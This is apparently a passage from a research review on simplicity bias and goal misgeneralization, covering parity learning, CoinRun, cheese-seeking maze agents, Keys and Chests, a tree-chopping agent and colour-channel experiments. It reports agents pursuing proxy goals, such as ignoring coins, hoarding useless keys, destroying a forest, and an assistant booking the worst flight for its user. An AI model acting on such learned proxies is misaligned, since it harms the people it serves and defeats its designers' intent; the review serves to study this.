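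The network trained with the penalty still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4 per cent, so both had learned to use colour. The network with the penalty had also learned the shapes of the digits, and it usually relied on shape when the two conflicted. Preventing starvation therefore led the network to learn a composite of colour and shape instead of a simple correlate, and the composite performed better.

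Starvation also favors whatever the network learns first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one. Even when networks learned both, the easy one usually accounted for much more of their internal activity. When training began with the hard feature, the gap disappeared once the researchers counted all the input patterns that made up that feature.

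### What an interaction costs to learn

Suppose the label is the parity of 3 features out of 30. Finding only two of the three doesn't improve predictions, so learning the rule might seem to require trying all 4,060 possible sets of three.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary networks nevertheless learn it. They tried 10, 20 and 30 inputs with two, three or four relevant ones, and every type of network they tested, including a small transformer, solved every combination in at least some runs. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. During the plateau, the weights moved steadily towards the relevant inputs, so the networks were not searching at random. When trained repeatedly on a small set of examples, some networks first memorised the training data and generalised only much later, which researchers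 call *grokking*.

However, more training doesn't always lead networks to learn more features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* that the simplicity bias of certain two-layer networks grows stronger late in training on data with an exclusive-or pattern.

Parity becomes much easier to learn if smaller combinations of its features are useful too. A *staircase function* adds up products that grow by one feature at a time, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network can learn x₁ first, then use it to find x₂, and so on. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same network architecture on a product of 10 features out of 30 and on the ten-step staircase that ends with that product. It learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the product alone.

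Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalise this with a quantity called the *leap*, the largest number of new features that the network has to discover at once. They conjecture that with d random inputs and a leap of k, training takes about d^(k−1) steps, with a minimum of about d, and they prove a version of this for some two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the formula gives:

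| Features in the largest product | Steps for the product alone | Steps for the full staircase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 100 |

By this estimate, learning an exclusive or of two features is practical, and learning becomes impractical only when many features have to be learned together. "Only red crosses" has a leap of 1 because a network can learn it in stages, and even a complex combination can be learnable if its parts are rewarded along the way. The estimates assume independent, random inputs, and other work has found that parity can be easier to learn when the inputs have more structure.

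These results concern interactions that networks need in order to predict the labels. They show that networks can learn interactions, but not that they will when a simpler feature would earn the same score. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that they often won't.

### What recent work on transformers adds

Most of these experiments used small networks, while today's language models are transformers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 largely confirm the preference for simple features. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports earlier findings that deep transformers typically learn interactions between few inputs before those between many. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a simplified transformer in which attention heads, the parts that combine information from different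 positions, learn one feature at a time, starting with the most prominent. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the starvation argument to language. If grammatical patterns produce much larger gradients than meaning, training makes far slower progress on meaning.

This bias can make transformers less accurate. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers trained on corrupted inputs and tested on clean ones. For parity, the best rule for the corrupted inputs is also the right rule for the clean ones. For other functions, a simpler rule may do best on corrupted inputs, and a transformer that learns it will make mistakes on clean ones.

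Other recent results suggest that networks' preference for simple features depends on the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels as briefly as possible, counting both the rule and the corrections for its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time and a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the perfect rule gives the shorter description after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples. If the shortcut is always right, the perfect rule never gives the shorter description. In their experiments, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

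The optimiser also affects how networks learn features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studied a simplified version of Muon, a recent alternative to standard gradient descent. In linear networks and a simple form of attention, this version removed the tendency to learn one feature at a time. Changing optimisers may therefore change which proxies models learn, so results from standard gradient descent may not carry over to other optimisers.

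Language models can also avoid a large leap by writing out intermediate steps. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers can learn functions such as parity this way, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples). In one case it analyses, the model first computes products of two inputs, and the reward scores each product, which replaces one large interaction with several small ones. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a parity task on which supervised fine-tuning followed by standard reinforcement learning failed. Training succeeded when the researchers gave the model part of the solution and adjusted how much they revealed.

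## Games and gridworlds in which agents learned the wrong goal

Several groups have trained agents in simple games where two goals earned the same reward, then changed the games so that the goals conflicted and observed which one the agents pursued. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

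### Agents and devices

An agent that earns little in a new environment may have the wrong goal, or it may no longer be able to do anything useful. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing two explanations of its path. On the first, it is an "agent" that tries, more or less reliably, to reach some goal. On the second, it is a "device" that has a fixed set of responses to what it observes, and no goal. Write τ for the path, R for a goal, d for a device, and η for the probability we give each goal or device in advance. Then:

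P(τ, if an agent) = the sum over all goals R of P(τ | R) × η(R)

P(τ, if a device) = the sum over all devices d of P(τ | d) × η(d)

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and the first number is, on average, larger than the second.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted paths across a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that a path heading straight for the goal's former location came from an agent. The probability was only 7 per cent for paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route.

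The same calculation can estimate which goal an agent has, but only from a list someone has drawn up. Every goal on the list for this grid was to reach a single square, so the calculation could not have found a composite goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior probabilities for goals are generally hard to choose, and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. For their games, they instead proposed a likely goal and checked whether the agent's behaviour fitted it.

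### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random positions. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

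Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it, and higher percentages helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

The proxy "move right" is bizarre but simple. It would be an additive composite if the agent also valued the coin slightly. The first results left this open, because Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than they calculated an agent that could not see it would. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the same kind of agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random. The gap is too large to be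 chance, but the trained agent also avoids monsters and pits, so it survives to run into more coins.

In the best control, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and tested the same agents again. The agents scored almost exactly as before, so they had been collecting coins only by chance. Those agents, at least, placed little or no value on the coin itself.

### Right, or to the wall?

An agent whose goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level would also have behaved perfectly in training. To test whether the agent had this goal, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent with this goal should have stopped at the wall, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

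Their agents had two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, but the actor kept going. The critic had learned a proxy for the coin, and the actor had learned a different proxy for what the critic valued, which Langosco and colleagues call "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

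They conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, even though the two share most of their network. A likely reason is that they are trained for different tasks. The critic predicts reward, and in training there was always a wall where the reward was. The actor only chooses the next action, and moving right was nearly always a good choice, so it could do well without recognising the wall.

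The CoinRun agent therefore contained two simple correlates of reward that had agreed throughout training. Inferring its goal from the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer. Researchers could similarly miss a composite proxy in one part of an agent if they examined only the other part.

### Cheese, lines and keys

In a second game, a mouse has to find cheese in a randomly generated maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top-right corner during training. When they later moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

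They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 cells. Mice trained with wider regions found cheese elsewhere in the maze more often. But the mice still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though location was an imperfect guide to the reward.

In another version, with no cheese and no special location, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. In the test it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent had generalised by colour rather than shape, though other researchers later re-analysed what it had learned.

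Keys and Chests is a maze game in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. The test had twice as many keys as chests. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in the top-right corner of the screen.

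They describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this proxy partly because it meets keys more often than rewards, which makes key-collecting easier to learn. The additive proxy in the mouse experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues comes from a later version of this game.

### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues built a game in which the intended goal depends on how objects interact. The agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields earn no points, so they are worth collecting only while monsters remain.

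The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. The agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had learned what to do once the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

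Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that would have done well in the short episodes, from preferring shields to apples only when there are monsters, as intended, to always preferring shields. The agents trained on short episodes were somewhere in between, since they collected more shields than agents trained on long episodes, but fewer than they would have if they always preferred shields.

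We can express this with the test from the red cross. Let a shield be worth 1 when there are monsters and v when there are none, and let having no shield be worth 0 either way. The interaction is then 1 − 0 − v + 0, or 1 − v. It is 1 for the intended goal (v = 0) and 0 for an agent that always values shields equally (v = 1). If v were between 0 and 1, the agent would have learned only part of the interaction.

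However, the published results are averages over eight agents, so we can't tell from them whether every agent valued useless shields at half or some valued them fully and others ignored them. Either way, the error made the goal less interactive than the designers intended. It isn't very bizarre either, since people also keep protection they no longer need.

### Seven trees

In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down. The world is a 10-by-10 grid with room for 10 trees, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. With n trees left, the probability of a new one at each step is 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11, with a minimum of one in a million. The probability is 0.26 with seven trees and 0.17 with three, but an agent that chops down the last tree has to wait about a million steps on average for another. The world never resets, and the agent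 keeps learning.

The researchers measured how strongly the agent pursued trees at different stages. They gave it a fixed number of trees, replaced each one as soon as the agent chopped it down, and compared its score with those of a random policy and a greedy one. The agent's behaviour changed as follows:

1. At first it acted randomly and rarely chopped a tree, so there were usually 10.
2. As it became more skilled, it earned more. It chopped even when only one to three trees remained, and destroyed the forest in most copies of the world.
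3. After a long period with almost no reward, it stopped pursuing trees when there were only one to three, and the forest recovered.
4. In the end it pursued trees no more than a random policy would when there were one to six, and much more strongly when there were seven or more.

The agent first learned the wrong goal, which was to chop trees as fast as possible. That goal is a simple correlate of reward, and it worked as long as the agent was too clumsy to destroy the forest. Only later did the agent learn to chop less when trees were scarce, as the designers wanted. The resulting rule, "chop trees, but only when at least seven are left", is an interactive composite that matches the designers' intent, though it looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know how the trees grow.

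The final rule shows that reinforcement learning can produce an interaction between features when the reward depends on it. The rule may also become a proxy in a different world. In the researchers' measurements, every tree grew back at once, so holding back had no benefit, yet the agent still held back when there were six trees or fewer. The agent may not have been able to tell that the trees now grew differently, so this isn't strong evidence that it valued restraint. But it suggests that a bizarre composite could form when an agent learns a threshold that makes sense in one environment and keeps applying it where the reason for it no longer holds.

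### Inside the maze-solving network

Most of these studies looked only at behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) also examined the network inside one of the cheese-seeking mice. Turner, who had argued that reward strengthens context-dependent tendencies, proposed and supervised the project. The network had 3.5 million parameters and had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

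The researchers collected more than 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They then tried to predict from three distances whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

| Distances used in the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
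| All except the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| All except the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these three distances was large, so its choice was not just random. However, the distances left many of the outcomes unexplained.

In a longer statistical write-up, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner argue that if the mouse gave the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounted each by the number of steps needed to reach it, straight-line distance should have almost no effect on its behavior when path lengths stay the same. But moving the cheese closer to the corner in straight-line distance apparently did affect this mouse. They suggest that a single formula for its values might sound "gerrymandered" and depend on a "strange" mixture of maze properties. They find it more natural to describe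 the mouse as a coalition of simple tendencies whose influence varies with the situation.

Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to an interactive composite that is also a proxy. If cheese attracts the mouse more strongly when the cheese is near the corner, the value of one feature depends on another. The origin of this is understandable, because the training reward was always for cheese near the corner, just as it was always for a red cross in the earlier example.

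But Grietzer and Turner also offer a simpler explanation. The mouse might gain some value on every turn, more when it is close to the corner, plus a fixed value for touching the cheese. If it also discounts the future and doesn't know that touching the cheese ends the game, it should prefer cheese that is near the corner and reachable in few steps. The evidence is strongest for these two effects. The mouse's goal would then be an additive composite. Grietzer and Turner doubt that this explanation would survive a detailed check, but they had not done one.

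The remaining effect, that of straight-line distance to the cheese, would count most directly against it, but the evidence for this effect is weaker. Straight-line distance is closely correlated with the number of steps, and leaving it out did not reduce the accuracy at all in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

Mini and colleagues also ran a smaller analysis on 13 networks, including this one, trained with cheese in regions from 3 to 15 squares wide. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner or many steps away. Straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. This kind of training thus regularly produces the two strong effects. Mice trained with regions only one or two squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the corner area. This resembles the results on classifiers, which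 tended to rely on one easy feature when it was perfectly reliable but sometimes blended features when each was imperfect.

### Editing the mouse's goals

Partway through the network, the activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

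They could also steer the mouse by setting a single number in one channel to a large positive value, which often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for locations far from the path to the top-right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

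Another method was to record the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze and take the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, while adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects.

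These edits are good evidence that the network handles the cheese and the corner at least partly separately, and that both affect what the mouse does. They provide less evidence about how much the mouse values either. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may change what the mouse sees without changing its preferences. Two separate mechanisms also don't imply an additive composite, because a later layer could still combine them interactively.

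The cheese and the corner don't explain all of the mouse's behaviour either. In some mazes it went to neither and settled some way short of the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* adds that the problem may come from specific channels that are unreliable in unfamiliar mazes. If so, part of what looks like a second goal may be a failure of perception.

### How much a small weight can matter

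Even if a proxy is only an additive composite, it can produce very bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a user called Alice. She dislikes cost, stops and flying at night, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant searches for weights that predict her choices, and it happens to find 1, −5 and 2. In one of the two training examples, Alice picks the first of these flights:

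| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, at night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights put the same flight first because it is the only one without a stop. The learned weights also fit the other training example, but they favour expensive flights at night. When the assistant has to book a new flight, it picks the worst one for Alice. The example shows that such a composite can fit the training data, but because it uses no neural network, it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

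In Alice's case the learned weights are badly wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a very small error can be enough. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1, and then to a final state, which gives a large reward M, before it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, while the agent can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

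Suppose that M is 100 and ε is 0.01. The best policy is to keep moving. Now suppose the agent optimises a slightly different reward, which pays 5 for being in the intermediate state because that state leads to the final one:

| Policy | True reward per step | Altered reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

Under the altered reward, the agent now does best by staying in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. A much smaller change would have the same effect, because staying is better than moving if the altered reward for the intermediate state exceeds ε × M / (1 + ε). That threshold is about 0.99 here, less than a hundredth of the reward for the final state.

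Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment this sensitive. The agent can only rarely reach the highly rewarding states, and some states that lead towards them give much less reward than average and are easy to revisit. The game Montezuma's Revenge is similar. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. In earlier experiments, agents trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

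Keys and Chests only partly meets these conditions. An agent that overvalues keys wastes time, but each key disappears when the agent collects it, so the agent usually gets to the chests eventually, unless it gets stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory.

In Marklund and colleagues' example, the odd weight is in the reward itself, and the agent optimises that reward correctly. They prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can introduce this kind of error, because people often choose an option for what it will lead to, while the method assumes they choose it for what it provides immediately. This explains how a reward model can contain a composite, but it does not show that an agent would learn one from a correct reward.

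### Composites that these tests could miss

In most of these experiments, the researchers linked one obvious feature to the reward, broke the link, and checked whether the agent followed the feature. This is a good way to show that an agent has the wrong goal, but it isn't well suited to finding out everything that goal includes.

The yellow line is the simplest example. Offering a yellow gem and a red line is like offering a red ball and a blue cross, so the test could not distinguish an agent that values only yellow things from one that also values diagonal lines, but less. To tell them apart, the researchers would also have needed to offer the red line by itself. Their result does count against a strictly interactive goal, since an agent that valued only yellow lines would have had no reason to prefer the gem unless it mistook the gem for a line.

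In Keys and Chests, too, two different goals could lead an agent to collect keys first. The agent might give every key and chest a fixed value and value keys more. Or it might value chests only when no keys are left, which would make its goal an interactive composite. The two agents would behave differently if they already had a key and were one step from a chest and 20 steps from another key. The agent with fixed values should normally open the chest on the way to the key, while the one with the interactive goal should walk past it.

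A composite proxy could also depend on something that stayed the same in training and testing. If an agent moved right only in levels with a certain kind of background, and every training and test level had that background, it would look like an agent that always moves right.

Researchers who want to demonstrate goal misgeneralization have good reason to link the reward to something easy to learn, such as a direction or a corner, so these agents, unsurprisingly, mostly learned simple correlates. The results are much weaker evidence of what agents learn when no single feature reliably predicts the reward. The maze-solving network is the main exception, because its cheese moved around within the corner region, and its behaviour was also the most complicated.

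Shah and colleagues report one case that nobody had set up to demonstrate the problem. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, with an expert partner to learn from. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always chose the wrong order. The agent kept following it and lost more and more points, even though it could observe its own rewards. "Follow your partner" is again a simple and fairly sensible correlate of reward. But this test also changed only one thing, so it could not show whether the agent's willingness to follow depended on anything else.

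A better experiment would vary several features independently and test each agent in many situations. Brown and Young did this in their mazes, offering every agent all 276 pairs of 24 kinds of object.

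## Maze experiments that separate one feature from another

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. It later chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to value colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on simplified versions of that task and found a different explanation for the choice (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

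The researchers first noticed a flaw in the original test. The agent saw a shrunken picture of the maze, and the shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20 per cent of the time. In many trials, the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object it could see. The researchers built a 5 by 5 maze with no dead ends, in which both objects stayed visible. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train hundreds that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

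Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When the second object was invisible, this happened in about 20 per cent of levels, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference for it. They also recorded how many steps each agent took, to tell whether it had an unexpected preference or was just wandering. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one about 96.

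### Yellow is two colours

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A preference for colour over shape would not explain why changing the line from red to green mattered so much.

The explanation lies in how the network receives pictures. It gets three grids of numbers, called *channels*, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. On a black background, the objects look like this:

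| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (rewarded in training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see the red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to value colour. An agent that relies on the red channel sees both objects, and if it chooses the red line, it appears to value shape.

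To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. Some preferred red, about as many preferred green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that these agents used both channels. Which channel an agent used depended on its random seed. In a regression, an agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56).

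Reliance on the green channel cannot fully explain a preference for a green line over a yellow gem, because both are bright in that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line were the ones that relied on the green channel. If so, something else must also have influenced their choice, such as the line's shape or an aversion to the red in the gem. Their goal would then include at least two features, although the experiment is usually interpreted as testing one feature against another.

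### Is the green channel a bizarre goal?

"Bright in the green channel" is a single feature in the network's input, so as a goal it is a simple correlate of the reward. It looks bizarre only to people who don't know how the picture is encoded, because it covers green, yellow, cyan and white things but not red, blue, purple or black ones. Someone who watched an agent chase yellow gems, green lines and white lines while ignoring red ones might conclude that it valued an arbitrary list of colours.

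In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line was visible in only one color channel, so the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. The researchers could not explain this result.

The yellow line and the gem are equally visible in the red channel, so an agent that used only that channel could distinguish them only by shape, and should have preferred the line. The agents that chose the gem were probably also responding to the green in the yellow line. Other tests support this. Some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one in more than 80 per cent of levels, so they stepped on the green or blue line less often than if it had been invisible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have taken the green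 and blue lines for walls.

The goal "red light without green light" is a composite in terms of the network's color channels, because it uses two of them and gives green a negative value. To a human it is close to plain "red", since nobody asked for something red would bring something yellow, which combines red and green light. Whether a goal counts as a composite therefore depends on the list of features, so a fair test has to fix that list before anyone looks at the results.

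The preference for one channel also appears outside this maze. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) describes simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. Arms trained without randomised visuals did noticeably worse when a distracting object contained red, which suggested they identified the target mainly as a large red region. Arms trained with randomised visuals were barely affected.

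### One agent in five hundred

In the largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents, again differing only in seed, to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels. They then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Most agents behaved in one of a few common ways, but several behaved unlike any of the others.

Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The gem has blue light, which the yellow line lacks, while the line has the right shape. An additive composite that gives blue more weight than shape would produce this preference, so the agent is unusual but its goal need not be complicated. The same is true of Agent-8894, from the earlier yellow-line experiment, which preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. Weights of 3 for the line shape, 2 for green and 1 for red would give these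 objects values of 5, 4 and 3.

Agent-2875 is a better candidate for an interactive composite. It strongly preferred purple lines, which are bright in both red and blue, but did worse than a random agent when each of the two available lines was bright in only one channel. Its goal is interactive if it values red and blue highly together but hardly at all separately. However, its network might instead fail to detect lines below a certain total brightness. Its poor performance on single-channel lines looks more like a failure of perception than indifference, because an indifferent agent that wandered at random would have done better.

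Each test used 1,000 levels, so chance typically shifts a preference near 50 per cent by only about 1.6 percentage points. The large oddities are therefore real, but smaller ones may be due to chance. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all of these preferences were within 5 points of an even split, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the cycle to chance.

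These agents show that a rare seed can give an agent an unusual goal without making it less competent at its original task. They don't show that the goal is intricate, because eleven pairs are enough to reveal an odd preference but too few to work out the rule behind it.

### A score for every object

Brown and Young used many more pairs. They trained 12 agents to seek one kind of object each, such as a red cross or a black ring. They then copied each agent and trained the copies to seek a second object, which was red or black. This gave 96 agents with two stages of training, each lasting 3 million steps. Further training runs that included distractors brought the total to 298 agents, which by their count came from 190 unique training pipelines.

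The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 kinds of object, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to seek. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes in new mazes (27,600 per agent) and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Agents trained to find one object could easily have behaved erratically when given a choice of two. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a single score, as chess players have ratings. With the scores on a suitable scale, the chance that an agent chooses A over B is:

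P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two objects with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an object that scores 2 higher than the other has an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct in 89.73 per cent of cases. So the agents behaved largely as if they had a consistent ranking of objects, although training had not required one.

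The 89.73 per cent figure is evidence that the agents had stable preferences, but it doesn't show whether those preferences were additive, with colour and shape valued separately, or interactive, with value depending on the combination. An agent that sought only red crosses, blue rings and black diamonds would also fit a model that gives each object a single score.

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much that feature matters to an agent. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, though the one trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. In the classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues trained, colour had dominated instead. Which feature matters more seems to depend on the specific colours and shapes and on how the particular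 network represents them.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young found that the agents trained in two stages generally kept much of what they had learned in the first. One trained to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses learned to value crosses, but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more kinds of object.

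Ordinary training produced this composite proxy without anyone choosing its parts. The agent's liking for blue diamonds would seem bizarre to someone who saw only the second stage, in which every reward was for a red cross, but it could have been predicted from the agent's history. The result fits the view that the odd parts of a goal come from things that once earned reward, and it counts against the idea that training always ends at the simplest goal that fits the latest data.

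When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*, in which an animal that has learned to expect food from a light learns little about a sound later added to the light. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of training order when the goals did not share a feature.

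### Predicting values from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone, using a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. The value of an object is:

V(object) = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that records which of four colours and six shapes the object has. The *saliency matrix* S is a table of numbers, the same for every agent, that converts the hidden numbers into a value for each feature. The value of a red cross is then the value of red plus the value of cross. The chance that the agent goes to a lone object rather than wandering until time runs out is e^V / (1 + e^V).

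Simulated training raises the goal's value until it reaches a target, 1/τ, where τ is a number fitted to the data. The fitted value of 0.698 gives a target of about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81 per cent of the time. If training runs until the goal reaches its target, the hidden numbers become:

w(new) = w(old) + [(1/τ − V(goal)) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

The fraction contains the shortfall in the goal's value, and Sᵀφ determines how the change is shared among the hidden numbers. The settings of w that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training *projects* w onto that surface by moving it to the nearest point. The agent therefore changes as little as possible while still learning the new goal.

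A simplified example reproduces the main findings. Suppose that learning about one feature doesn't affect the others, that crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds, and that all values start at 0 with a target of 1.5. This ratio roughly matches the fitted learning rates of 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
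|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the agent starts its second stage with red already worth 0.75, so the value of a red cross is only 0.75 short of the target. Training adds two thirds of that difference to the value of crosses and the rest to the value of red, which leaves crosses with half the value they would have had without the earlier training. The agent still values diamonds, because nothing in the second stage reduces their value. It values a red diamond at 1.75 and a red cross at 1.50, so it prefers its old goal to the one it has just been trained to seek.

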